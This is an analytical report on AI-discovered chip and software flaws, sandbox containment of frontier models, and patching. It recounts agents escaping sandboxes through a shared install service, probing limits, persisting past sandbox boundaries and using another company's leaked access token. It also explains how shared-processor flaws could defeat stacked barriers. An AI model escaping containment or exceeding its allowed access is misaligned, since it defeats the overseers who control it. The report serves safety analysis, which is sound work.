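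Tests on physical chips could reveal such flaws, but they take longer than simulations and often give noisy results. Some also need laboratory equipment, for instance to measure a chip's power use. The need for equipment is less of an obstacle for flaws that ordinary software can trigger. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025, researchers at VU Amsterdam found two new hardware flaws in Intel processors and showed that a program could use flaws of this family to read the kernel's memory. An AI agent with access to an ordinary computer could in principle run the same sort of experiment many times.

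### Whether any finding matches Altman's description

No published finding matches Altman's prediction at Stanford that models would find crazy bugs outside the threat model, possibly at the hardware level. The five flaws that AI found in Earl Grey are in hardware, but they were almost certainly not outside the threat model. MacDonald and colleagues gave the agents a written threat model, told them to look for violations of it, and counted a flaw only if it broke one of the project's security goals or a required safeguard was missing. The maintainers did not know about these flaws, but they were already worried about flaws of that kind.

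The EDK II flaw is further from Altman's description. It was a familiar kind of memory error, in firmware where people had recently found nine others. It was strikingly old and severe, but defenders have known for decades that code handling network messages can contain such errors.

Intel has argued that AI has so far changed how quickly bugs are found more than what kinds are found. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* says Mythos "did not change that distribution", meaning the large share of serious software bugs that involve memory. This conclusion suits Intel's business, because it sells processors with built-in defences against memory bugs. But the conclusion is consistent with the PHP and EDK II cases, in which AI found old mistakes of well-known types that people had overlooked.

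On the podcast, Altman went further and imagined AI using physics that people do not fully understand. No published work comes close to that. *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from the chipmaking supplier Arteris, leaves open whether AI's success with software will extend to chips. MJOLNIR has since partly answered that question, but only for ordinary design mistakes in small, open designs.

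### How much the silence shows

The lack of public cases may not count against the claim, because any chip flaws AI has found may well still be secret. Meltdown and Spectre stayed private for 216 days. If a researcher had reported a similar flaw on 1 September 2026 and the companies had kept it secret for as long, the public would not learn of it until 5 April 2027.

With a delay of 216 days, only flaws reported by 3 May, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, would be public by 5 December. Nearly everything that Mythos and later models might have found in processors would still be secret, so the public record is little guide to what AI found during most of 2026.

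Some flaws become public sooner. The EDK II flaw was made public about five months after Google found it, and AMD may need no new fix when a report fits a known pattern. In its notice on mishandled resource contention, AMD concluded that its existing advice on Spectre already covered a newly reported timing leak in its Ryzen processors. So if AI were finding many simple hardware flaws, a few should have become public by December.

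Researchers and companies can announce that they have found flaws without revealing the details. MacDonald and colleagues did this with five chip flaws, and Anthropic said in April that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, many of which were still unpatched. An AI company that had found a remarkable flaw in a major processor could do the same, and would have commercial reasons to. It might still hold back, because even a hint can help attackers find the flaw, as the leak of the PHP flaws showed. The risk could also last longer, because a faulty processor could take far longer to replace than PHP took to patch.

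## Whether a sandbox can hold a model that finds such bugs

Altman's two warnings are linked if a sandbox's barriers all depend on the same chip. Developers stack barriers so that an agent has to defeat all of them to get out. But a restricted process, the container around it and the virtual machine around that all rely on the same processor to enforce their limits, so a single flaw in the processor might defeat all three. The known escapes of 2026 had simpler causes than processor flaws.

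### The argument from shared hardware

The worry that a sandbox might not hold such a model is older than Altman's remarks. *Guillotine* (2025), by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali, proposes a new kind of hypervisor for holding powerful AI models. They thought existing techniques would not be enough, partly because a rogue AI might examine the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it.

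Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent faces three barriers that fail independently, each once in 100 tries. All three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or once in a million. Now suppose the chip beneath them has a flaw that lets the agent bypass all three once in 1,000 tries. The chance of escape rises to 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001), or about one in 1,000, which is roughly a thousand times higher than without the flaw.

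| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of escape per try |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers on a chip with the shared flaw | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Four barriers on the same flawed chip | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three barriers on the flawed chip and a fourth on separate hardware | About 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a fourth barrier on the same chip barely reduces the risk of escape, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the flaw that bypasses every barrier on that chip. Putting the fourth barrier on separate hardware makes escape about 100 times less likely.

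The chance of an escape also depends on the number of tries, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent one-in-a-million chance of escaping, at least one would escape in about 1 per cent of such tests. At one in 1,000, an escape would be almost certain. Real tries are not independent, though, because whether the chip has a usable flaw affects every agent's chance. An agent that finds a flaw can also tell the others, as the July agents did with the flaws they found.

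Nobody knows the true figures for a real sandbox. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing the reinforcement learning of any leading model. The company doubted that this could yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that engineers don't always know everything their models can do, according to Cirrone's *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* (2026). A failure rate measured with one model may therefore be wrong for the next.

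### Which barriers share a chip

OpenAI's engineers had carefully considered shared weaknesses, at least in software. The Stack, a technology news site, describes a public talk on 1 July in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared ways of building sandboxes for agents. He rejected containers because they share the host machine's kernel. He also considered gVisor, a Google tool that intercepts a program's requests before they reach the kernel, but an attacker could break gVisor and then the kernel.

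Bhardwaj preferred microVMs, virtual machines stripped down to a few essential parts. He said that escaping one would take a much harder series of exploits, but he did not say it was impossible.

A microVM also relies on processor features to isolate it from the host. Switching from containers to microVMs therefore removes the shared kernel, but the microVM and the host still run on the same processor. If models became good at finding flaws in those processor features, OpenAI's preferred design would be vulnerable even if its software had no bugs.

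That is far from certain, because the few flaws AI is publicly known to have found in chip designs were in a small security chip. The type of flaw also matters, since one that only leaks data, as Meltdown did, does not by itself let an agent out of the sandbox.

An agent that used a flaw to take full control of its host would not necessarily get online, because the equipment that blocks internet traffic is often separate from the machine running the sandbox. The agent would then also have to run code on that equipment or exploit some other mistake in the network. So the shared-hardware argument, though strong against several barriers on one machine, is much weaker against barriers on different machines.

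### Whether the 2026 failures were avoidable

The July attack fit the argument, except that the shared weakness was in software. The agents got around the sandboxes' other limits by taking over a software installation service that all the sandboxes could reach. OpenAI later tightened its isolation so that one compromised system would be less likely to give access to the internet or internal networks, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*.

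Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, thought OpenAI should never have built that connection. He told The Stack that agents do not need a live service to get software, because they could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put it somewhere the sandbox can read but not write to. This would have closed the route the agents used, but it would also have slowed their work, and an outside agent that handles requests could itself be attacked.

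In *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, Rosenquist (2026) blamed a lack of expertise. He argued that AI companies' technical brilliance is no substitute for cybersecurity experience.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question during the September pause in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), where he describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His account of July contains evidence for both sides. He criticises OpenAI for doing nothing after it saw an agent use the message board in May, and for rebuilding the software service in July without patching a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Any competent company can avoid such mistakes. But he also describes agents that combined several zero-days, which no company could have patched in advance.

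Green points out Anthropic and Google have had incidents too, and suspects the known cases may be "just the tip of the iceberg". If so, weak security at OpenAI doesn't fully explain the incidents.

There is also direct evidence that an ordinary virtual machine cannot hold a current model. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a blog post from the security firm Trail of Bits, whose author tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. The author had expected the model to get out, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". The author concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many points of attack, and that even giving it a display adds more. This supports Bhardwaj's preference for stripped-down machines but does not show how well those would hold a model.

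The critics are right that better design would have prevented most of the incidents. But the incidents don't show that a well-designed sandbox would have held, because the agents had an easy way out and did not need a difficult one. Nobody will learn whether hardware is the weak point until developers close the open network paths and agents have to get through stronger barriers to escape.

### Offline machines

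The surest protection against a flaw in shared components is to share nothing with other systems. An air gap, meaning physical separation from any network, protects even against undiscovered flaws because it does not rely on a chip or program to block access correctly.

Keirstead wanted something close to this for dangerous tests. He said high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction. An agent could take over every computer on its side and still couldn't send data the wrong way. But if the diode only lets data in, people need another way to get the results out, and if it only lets data out, the agent has a channel to the outside world.

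The *Guillotine* proposal goes further. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, describes it as an air-gapped chamber with fail-safes and hardware-enforced limits, like the containment structure of a nuclear plant. It is a design for a future system, so it offers no evidence yet about cost or reliability.

The main objection to air gaps is that they are inconvenient. Boneh's *Isolation*, a lecture for Stanford's computer security course, lists isolated hardware as one way to confine untrusted programs and notes that it is "difficult to manage". Czech Technical University's *Dealing with untrusted and legacy code* (2022) repeats Schneier's advice for anyone keeping an air-gapped computer: install as little software as possible, download it anonymously on a different computer, check its digital signatures and never connect the air-gapped computer to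 the internet again. These rules are tolerable for one laptop, but an AI developer would have to apply them to a data centre whose software changes constantly.

The loss of usefulness from keeping a model offline is greater still. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive. Offline machines therefore make most sense for training and for tests of dangerous abilities, where the model does not have to do useful work.

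### What OpenAI changed

As a compromise, OpenAI decided to stop giving its most advanced models internet access during training. Campbell (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* on 23 October, the day after Altman spoke at Stanford. OpenAI made the rule part of a wider policy in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the policy. During research, a model's commands run inside three barriers: a sandbox that limits permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls that cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. After the September escape, OpenAI also put internet blocks in two independent layers.

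The shared-hardware argument applies mainly to the sandbox and the virtual machine, which normally run on the same processor. The network controls are more likely to keep working if that processor has a flaw, but they are weaker than an air gap because somebody has to configure them correctly.

OpenAI continually tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported in October that the models could still defeat parts of the hardened containment. Continual testing makes sense because a barrier that stopped earlier models may not stop newer ones. But it can reveal only the flaws that the testing models are able to find, and a newer model in training may be better at finding flaws.

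The company also monitors everything its most advanced models produce during research. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and the work stops automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops the work. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, compared with about two and a half hours in September.

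According to 日本時事新聞, Control Room acts on the systems that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This also makes it useful against hardware flaws. Because the model usually runs outside the sandbox, an agent could take over the sandbox's processor without gaining control of the stop. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops. The remaining 35-second delay comes from systems that briefly store permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

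The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the model. In September the alert took about 12 minutes, so with the same monitoring, detection would take up most of the response time. Twelve minutes may still be fast enough. In July, agents were online for nearly three days before they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, so stopping them within an hour would probably have prevented that. But halting a model's output does not end programs it has already started on someone else's computer.

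### Ability and tendency

A model can be hard to confine because it is able to get out or because it keeps trying. Better sandboxes make escape attempts less likely to succeed, and better training should make them rarer. Much of what changed in 2026 was how persistently models tried. In July, OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a sandbox's limits, while a new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

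Training seems to have encouraged this. OpenAI found in its August investigation that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during one of the training runs behind the July research model. Training reinforced this behaviour because it sometimes earned rewards. The agents' persistence also mattered, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 93 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks discussed on the message board. Giving agents an acceptable way to abandon a hopeless task might therefore prevent some escapes without changing the sandbox.

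All of this could happen even if the model did not want freedom. The July agents were trying to do well on a test. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence of its models pursuing goals of their own in the three incidents it disclosed.

A model can also go beyond its task without breaking out of a sandbox, in which case a stronger virtual machine makes no difference. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access so they could download tools for attacking a simulated network. It found 19 cases in which agents went beyond the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said Sol had, among other things, used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The institute had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet,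 and it thought this might have contributed.

A model can become better at escaping a sandbox while becoming less likely to try. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits, but unlike Sol it never tried to break out in OpenAI's simulation of the July attack. This is good evidence that training can make models less likely to attempt escape, though the model that got online in September had also been penalized for escaping. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI keeps models in training behind barriers because it does not think developers can yet rely on alignment alone during research.

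After a model passes a safety review but before its public release, OpenAI's employees use it outside the research sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The company checks the model's behaviour beforehand and monitors all of its output, but safety then depends much less on whether the model could break out of a sandbox and much more on what it tries to do.

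## Whether patching can keep up, and what could replace it

Altman told his Stanford audience that he no longer believed people could simply patch every bug. Nobody has ever done that, so his statement matters mainly as a claim about whether defenders can patch quickly enough. Attackers often have a working exploit before most owners of vulnerable machines have installed the fix. AI speeds up work for both attackers and defenders, but it has barely shortened some of the defenders' slow tasks.

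### The five steps of a patch

A patch protects a machine only after people have completed five steps.

| Step | What AI has changed | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Models search far more code than people can | Little, if the model can read the code |
| Confirm it | Agents write tests that trigger a suspected flaw | Ruling out false reports and judging which real ones matter |
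| Fix it | Models draft repairs | Making sure the repair doesn't break other software |
| Distribute the fix | Little so far | Each supplier has to prepare its own version |
| Install it | Models help owners find and update affected machines | Testing, restarts and equipment that nobody maintains |

The first step has sped up the most. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 newly published CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Nobody knows how much of the growth is due to AI, because CVE records have no standard way to credit AI with a discovery.

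The steps after discovery have not kept up. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings by July but only 126 published CVEs. Some findings were probably duplicates or too minor to catalogue, and others may still have been under coordinated disclosure. Even so, many still seem to need checking or repair.

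Installing a patch can be the slowest step, and sometimes it is impossible. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article for the venture capital firm a16z, describes attacks this autumn on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates. The controllers' weaknesses had been public for months.

### Time to attack and time to fix

Several companies publish figures on how fast attackers exploit flaws and how fast defenders patch them. Ezra and Zhang cite Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, cites the security company Rapid7, and Poireault cites VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws. For patching times, Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, cites the credit-rating company Moody's.

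| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from disclosure to attack (Mandiant) | 2018–19 | 63 days |
| The same | 2023 | 5 days |
| The same | 2025 | 7 days before disclosure |
| Average time from disclosure to attack, high-severity flaws (Rapid7) | July to September 2026 | 3 days |
| Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck) | First half of 2026 | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
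| Median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use (Moody's) | Data from February 2026 | 87 days |
| Median time to patch other flaws (Moody's) | Data from February 2026 | 107 days |

The attack times differ so much because the companies count different things. Mandiant's average can fall below zero because it includes zero-days. Rapid7 followed only 43 newly exploited flaws. VulnCheck's median is probably longer because its list includes flaws that attackers began exploiting late.

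The attack times mark the first known attack on anyone, and many unpatched machines are never attacked, so attackers don't necessarily reach a typical machine 84 days (87 minus three) before its owner patches it. But the owner of a machine that is open to the internet can't count on having three months to patch it.

This gap existed before AI agents could do this kind of work. Mandiant's average had already fallen to five days by 2023. Ezra and Zhang argue that AI lets many more people take advantage of the gap. On 31 August, one operator set a few hundred agents to attack print-management software used by schools and offices. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download. They wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim in under four hours. They eventually got into 395 organisations in 48 countries.

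Such campaigns still seem unusual. Rapid7 found that AI had an operational role in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked that quarter, and people still chose the targets. But in November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google and Mandiant had found a system exploiting already patched flaws without human input.

AI also weakens the head start that coordinated disclosure gives defenders. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, starting with only a rough idea of the flaw.

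### Whether every bug needs a patch

Google's researchers saw attacks on only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. They recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August, or about 18 a month. If defenders knew which flaws would be attacked, they could patch those first and the rest later.

Defenders can make reasonable guesses about which flaws attackers will exploit. Of the 43 flaws that Rapid7 followed, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user, so a flaw of that kind on a machine open to the internet should be patched first. But setting priorities this way works only while attackers remain selective. Ezra and Zhang cite Timothée Chauvin of the research group Epoch AI, who thinks attackers ignore most flaws largely because they lack the time to exploit them. If he is right, AI will remove much of that limit.

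There was little sign of this in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the rate for all flaws in its data. That is reassuring about AI-found flaws, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen when most attackers have capable agents of their own.

### Why hardware is the harder case

Microcode or software updates can make some hardware flaws, such as Meltdown and Spectre, harder to exploit, but they slow the processor. Other flaws remain until someone replaces the chip.

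Suppose an organisation replaces its computers evenly over six years. One year after a corrected chip goes on sale, 83 per cent of the computers still have the old one, and after three years half do. If the chipmaker also needs two years to produce the corrected chip, half the computers are still vulnerable five years after the discovery. Moody's median for exploited flaws was 87 days, so the hardware repair takes about 21 times as long to reach the halfway point.

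These figures are invented, and real replacement is less regular. A cloud company might replace its most exposed servers first, while a factory may run the same equipment for decades. AI might help engineers correct the design or find a software workaround, but it can do little to speed up replacement, which depends on chip production and budgets. Finding flaws faster could even make things worse, because a new one might turn up in the replacement chips before the old chips are gone.

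Many hardware flaws are useful only to an attacker who can already run code on the machine. A company that runs only its own software is therefore less exposed than cloud providers and AI developers, which run code written by other people or by AI agents.

### Altman's "defense shield"

Altman did not explain at Stanford how his AI-run shield would work. The most concrete example so far is Shirudo (Japanese for "shield"), which OpenAI and the networking company Cisco released on 23 November. *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a free tool that protects Linux machines while their owners prepare a patch.

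Each shield is a small program that blocks the behaviour a vulnerability depends on. The owner's team first tests whether the shield stops the attack while letting ordinary requests through. A person then approves it, and the shield starts working without a restart. A security chip in the machine records which shields the team has loaded or removed.

In a demonstration, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield for a flaw in Java, a widely used programming language. The shield blocked an attack on a running search service, which kept working. This was only one test, run by Shirudo's developers under conditions they set. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* that Shirudo isn't ready for everyday use. It also requires a modified Linux kernel and a suitable security chip, so it is unlikely to reach the neglected machines that need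 it most.

A shield of this kind would do little against many hardware flaws, because it works at set points in the software that attacks like Meltdown don't have to pass through. It could help if an attacker had to use a particular driver or system feature to reach the flaw. Other AI defences might detect what the attacker did next, such as logging in with a stolen password.

### New designs, safer languages and proofs

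Collison suggested on the Cheeky Pint podcast that changing software's architecture would be harder than fixing bugs but would last longer. Altman agreed and thought AI would make the work affordable. He said people were talking about redesigning routers, operating systems and applications, and he described start-ups that assume models will keep getting smarter.

A good design can limit the damage from bugs nobody has found. For instance, a website could keep its customers' passwords on a separate machine from the code that strangers can reach. But neither man named a finished system of this kind, and a rewritten system would have new bugs. It would also have to work with old software, which was already an obstacle when PHP's developers were choosing a much smaller repair.

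Collison also asked whether programmers should rewrite PHP code in Rust or upgrade PHP itself. Altman didn't choose between them and talked about new architectures instead. Rust is a memory-safe language, which means that before a program runs, Rust rejects most code that could misuse memory. PHP's engine is written in C, which largely leaves such checks to the programmer. Both October flaws were memory errors, so an engine written in Rust might well have prevented them.

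Rust would not have prevented the flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which let outsiders run their own operating-system commands. Google saw one group of attackers using that flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within a week. Rust can't fix flaws in chips either, because its guarantees assume that memory keeps what a program writes there, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption. But Rust could prevent many firmware flaws, including memory errors like the one in EDK II.

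Mathematical proof offers a stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only the cases someone tries. Engineers specify exactly what a program or chip must do, then prove that the design always does it, with a computer checking each step. These proofs have taken a lot of labour. In the best-known example, researchers in Australia proved an operating system kernel called seL4 correct in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI that can prove difficult mathematical theorems should reduce that labour considerably.

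A proof covers only what the specification mentions, and the one for seL4 assumes that the hardware works. Chip designers can apply the same method to RTL before manufacture, which could catch logic mistakes like those in Earl Grey if the specification includes the rules they broke. A proof could have caught Meltdown only if the specification also limited what a program can learn from timing, and no proof about RTL would catch Rowhammer.

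| Remedy | What it can do about hardware flaws |
|---|---|
| AI-run shield | Block exploits that pass through software it watches |
| Redesigned systems | Limit the damage by separating machines, or include better chips |
| Memory-safe languages | Nothing for the chip itself, though they help with firmware |
| Proof that software is correct | Nothing, if the proof assumes a working chip |
| Proof that a chip design is correct | Prevent logic errors in future chips, but not physical effects |

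Only the first two rows can help chips already in use. Safer languages and proofs could still greatly reduce the number of software flaws, which accounted for nearly all the known damage of 2026.

### OpenAI's interest in the remedy

Some critics object to Altman proposing a remedy at all. AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) called it tone-deaf for AI companies to ask for a public effort against hacking they had enabled. Dellinger, who accused OpenAI of selling to both sides, pointed out that the company had urged the industry to monitor models' written reasoning but had not done this in its own work before the Hugging Face attack.

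OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to put advanced AI into defenders' hands, which plainly serves the company's commercial interest. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. But it also asks governments to require AI developers to secure their own systems, which would cost OpenAI money. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. That addresses the charge of neglect, but the announcement came before the work, so it contains no results.

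The security expert Bruce Schneier gives the best argument for supplying defenders anyway, in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*. He calls the July attack a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but he thinks attempts to restrict these abilities are futile because freely available models are only months behind. He writes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's bug-finding results with a smaller, cheaper model and better software around it. Restrictions also hurt defenders, as Hugging Face found when it had to use a Chinese model in the middle of an attack. Schneier sees no way to make models good at defence without making them good at attack.

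The print-management attack supports him, since its operator didn't need a restricted model. But "futile" is too strong. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. PHP's developers needed 71 days to produce their patches, and the median time to install a patch, according to Moody's, is another 87 days, or about five months in total. Letting defenders use a restricted model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could therefore give them roughly enough time for one round of software repairs, but not nearly enough to replace a generation of chips.

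Schneier's argument also doesn't address the complaint about OpenAI's own security. Defenders may need strong models, but they don't have to get them from OpenAI, and their need doesn't justify poor security for the company's models.

### Whether AI favours defenders in the long run

Francis deSouza (2026), chief operating officer of Google Cloud, predicts in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that developers will use AI to find vulnerabilities as they write software, which will make code harder to exploit than ever. Before that, he expects a "critical window of risk". His optimism makes sense because developers can search their code before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. But developers would have to keep searching, since Schneier warns that newer models will attack software that older models wrote.

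Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind VulnCheck's figures, also thought the evidence so far favoured defenders. By July, attackers were known to have used only one of Project Glasswing's 126 published flaws. The share of all known exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9 per cent in 2025 to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026.

According to Google, however, attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes a case that both sides could cite. Criminals had apparently used AI to build an exploit for an unknown flaw and planned to use it on a large scale, but Google stopped them first.

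Ezra and Zhang expect a difficult transition, with outbreaks like WannaCry, but not a collapse of the internet. WannaCry, a piece of malicious software, disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. At the pace Moody's measured, more than half of such flaws would still be unpatched after 59 days.

The period of risk is likely to last longer for hardware than for software. Chipmakers can use AI to search a design for bugs before manufacture, and they have more reason than software makers to do so because chips are so hard to fix afterwards. But chipmakers checked the chips already on the market with the methods they had when designing them, and future models will be able to search for bugs those methods missed.
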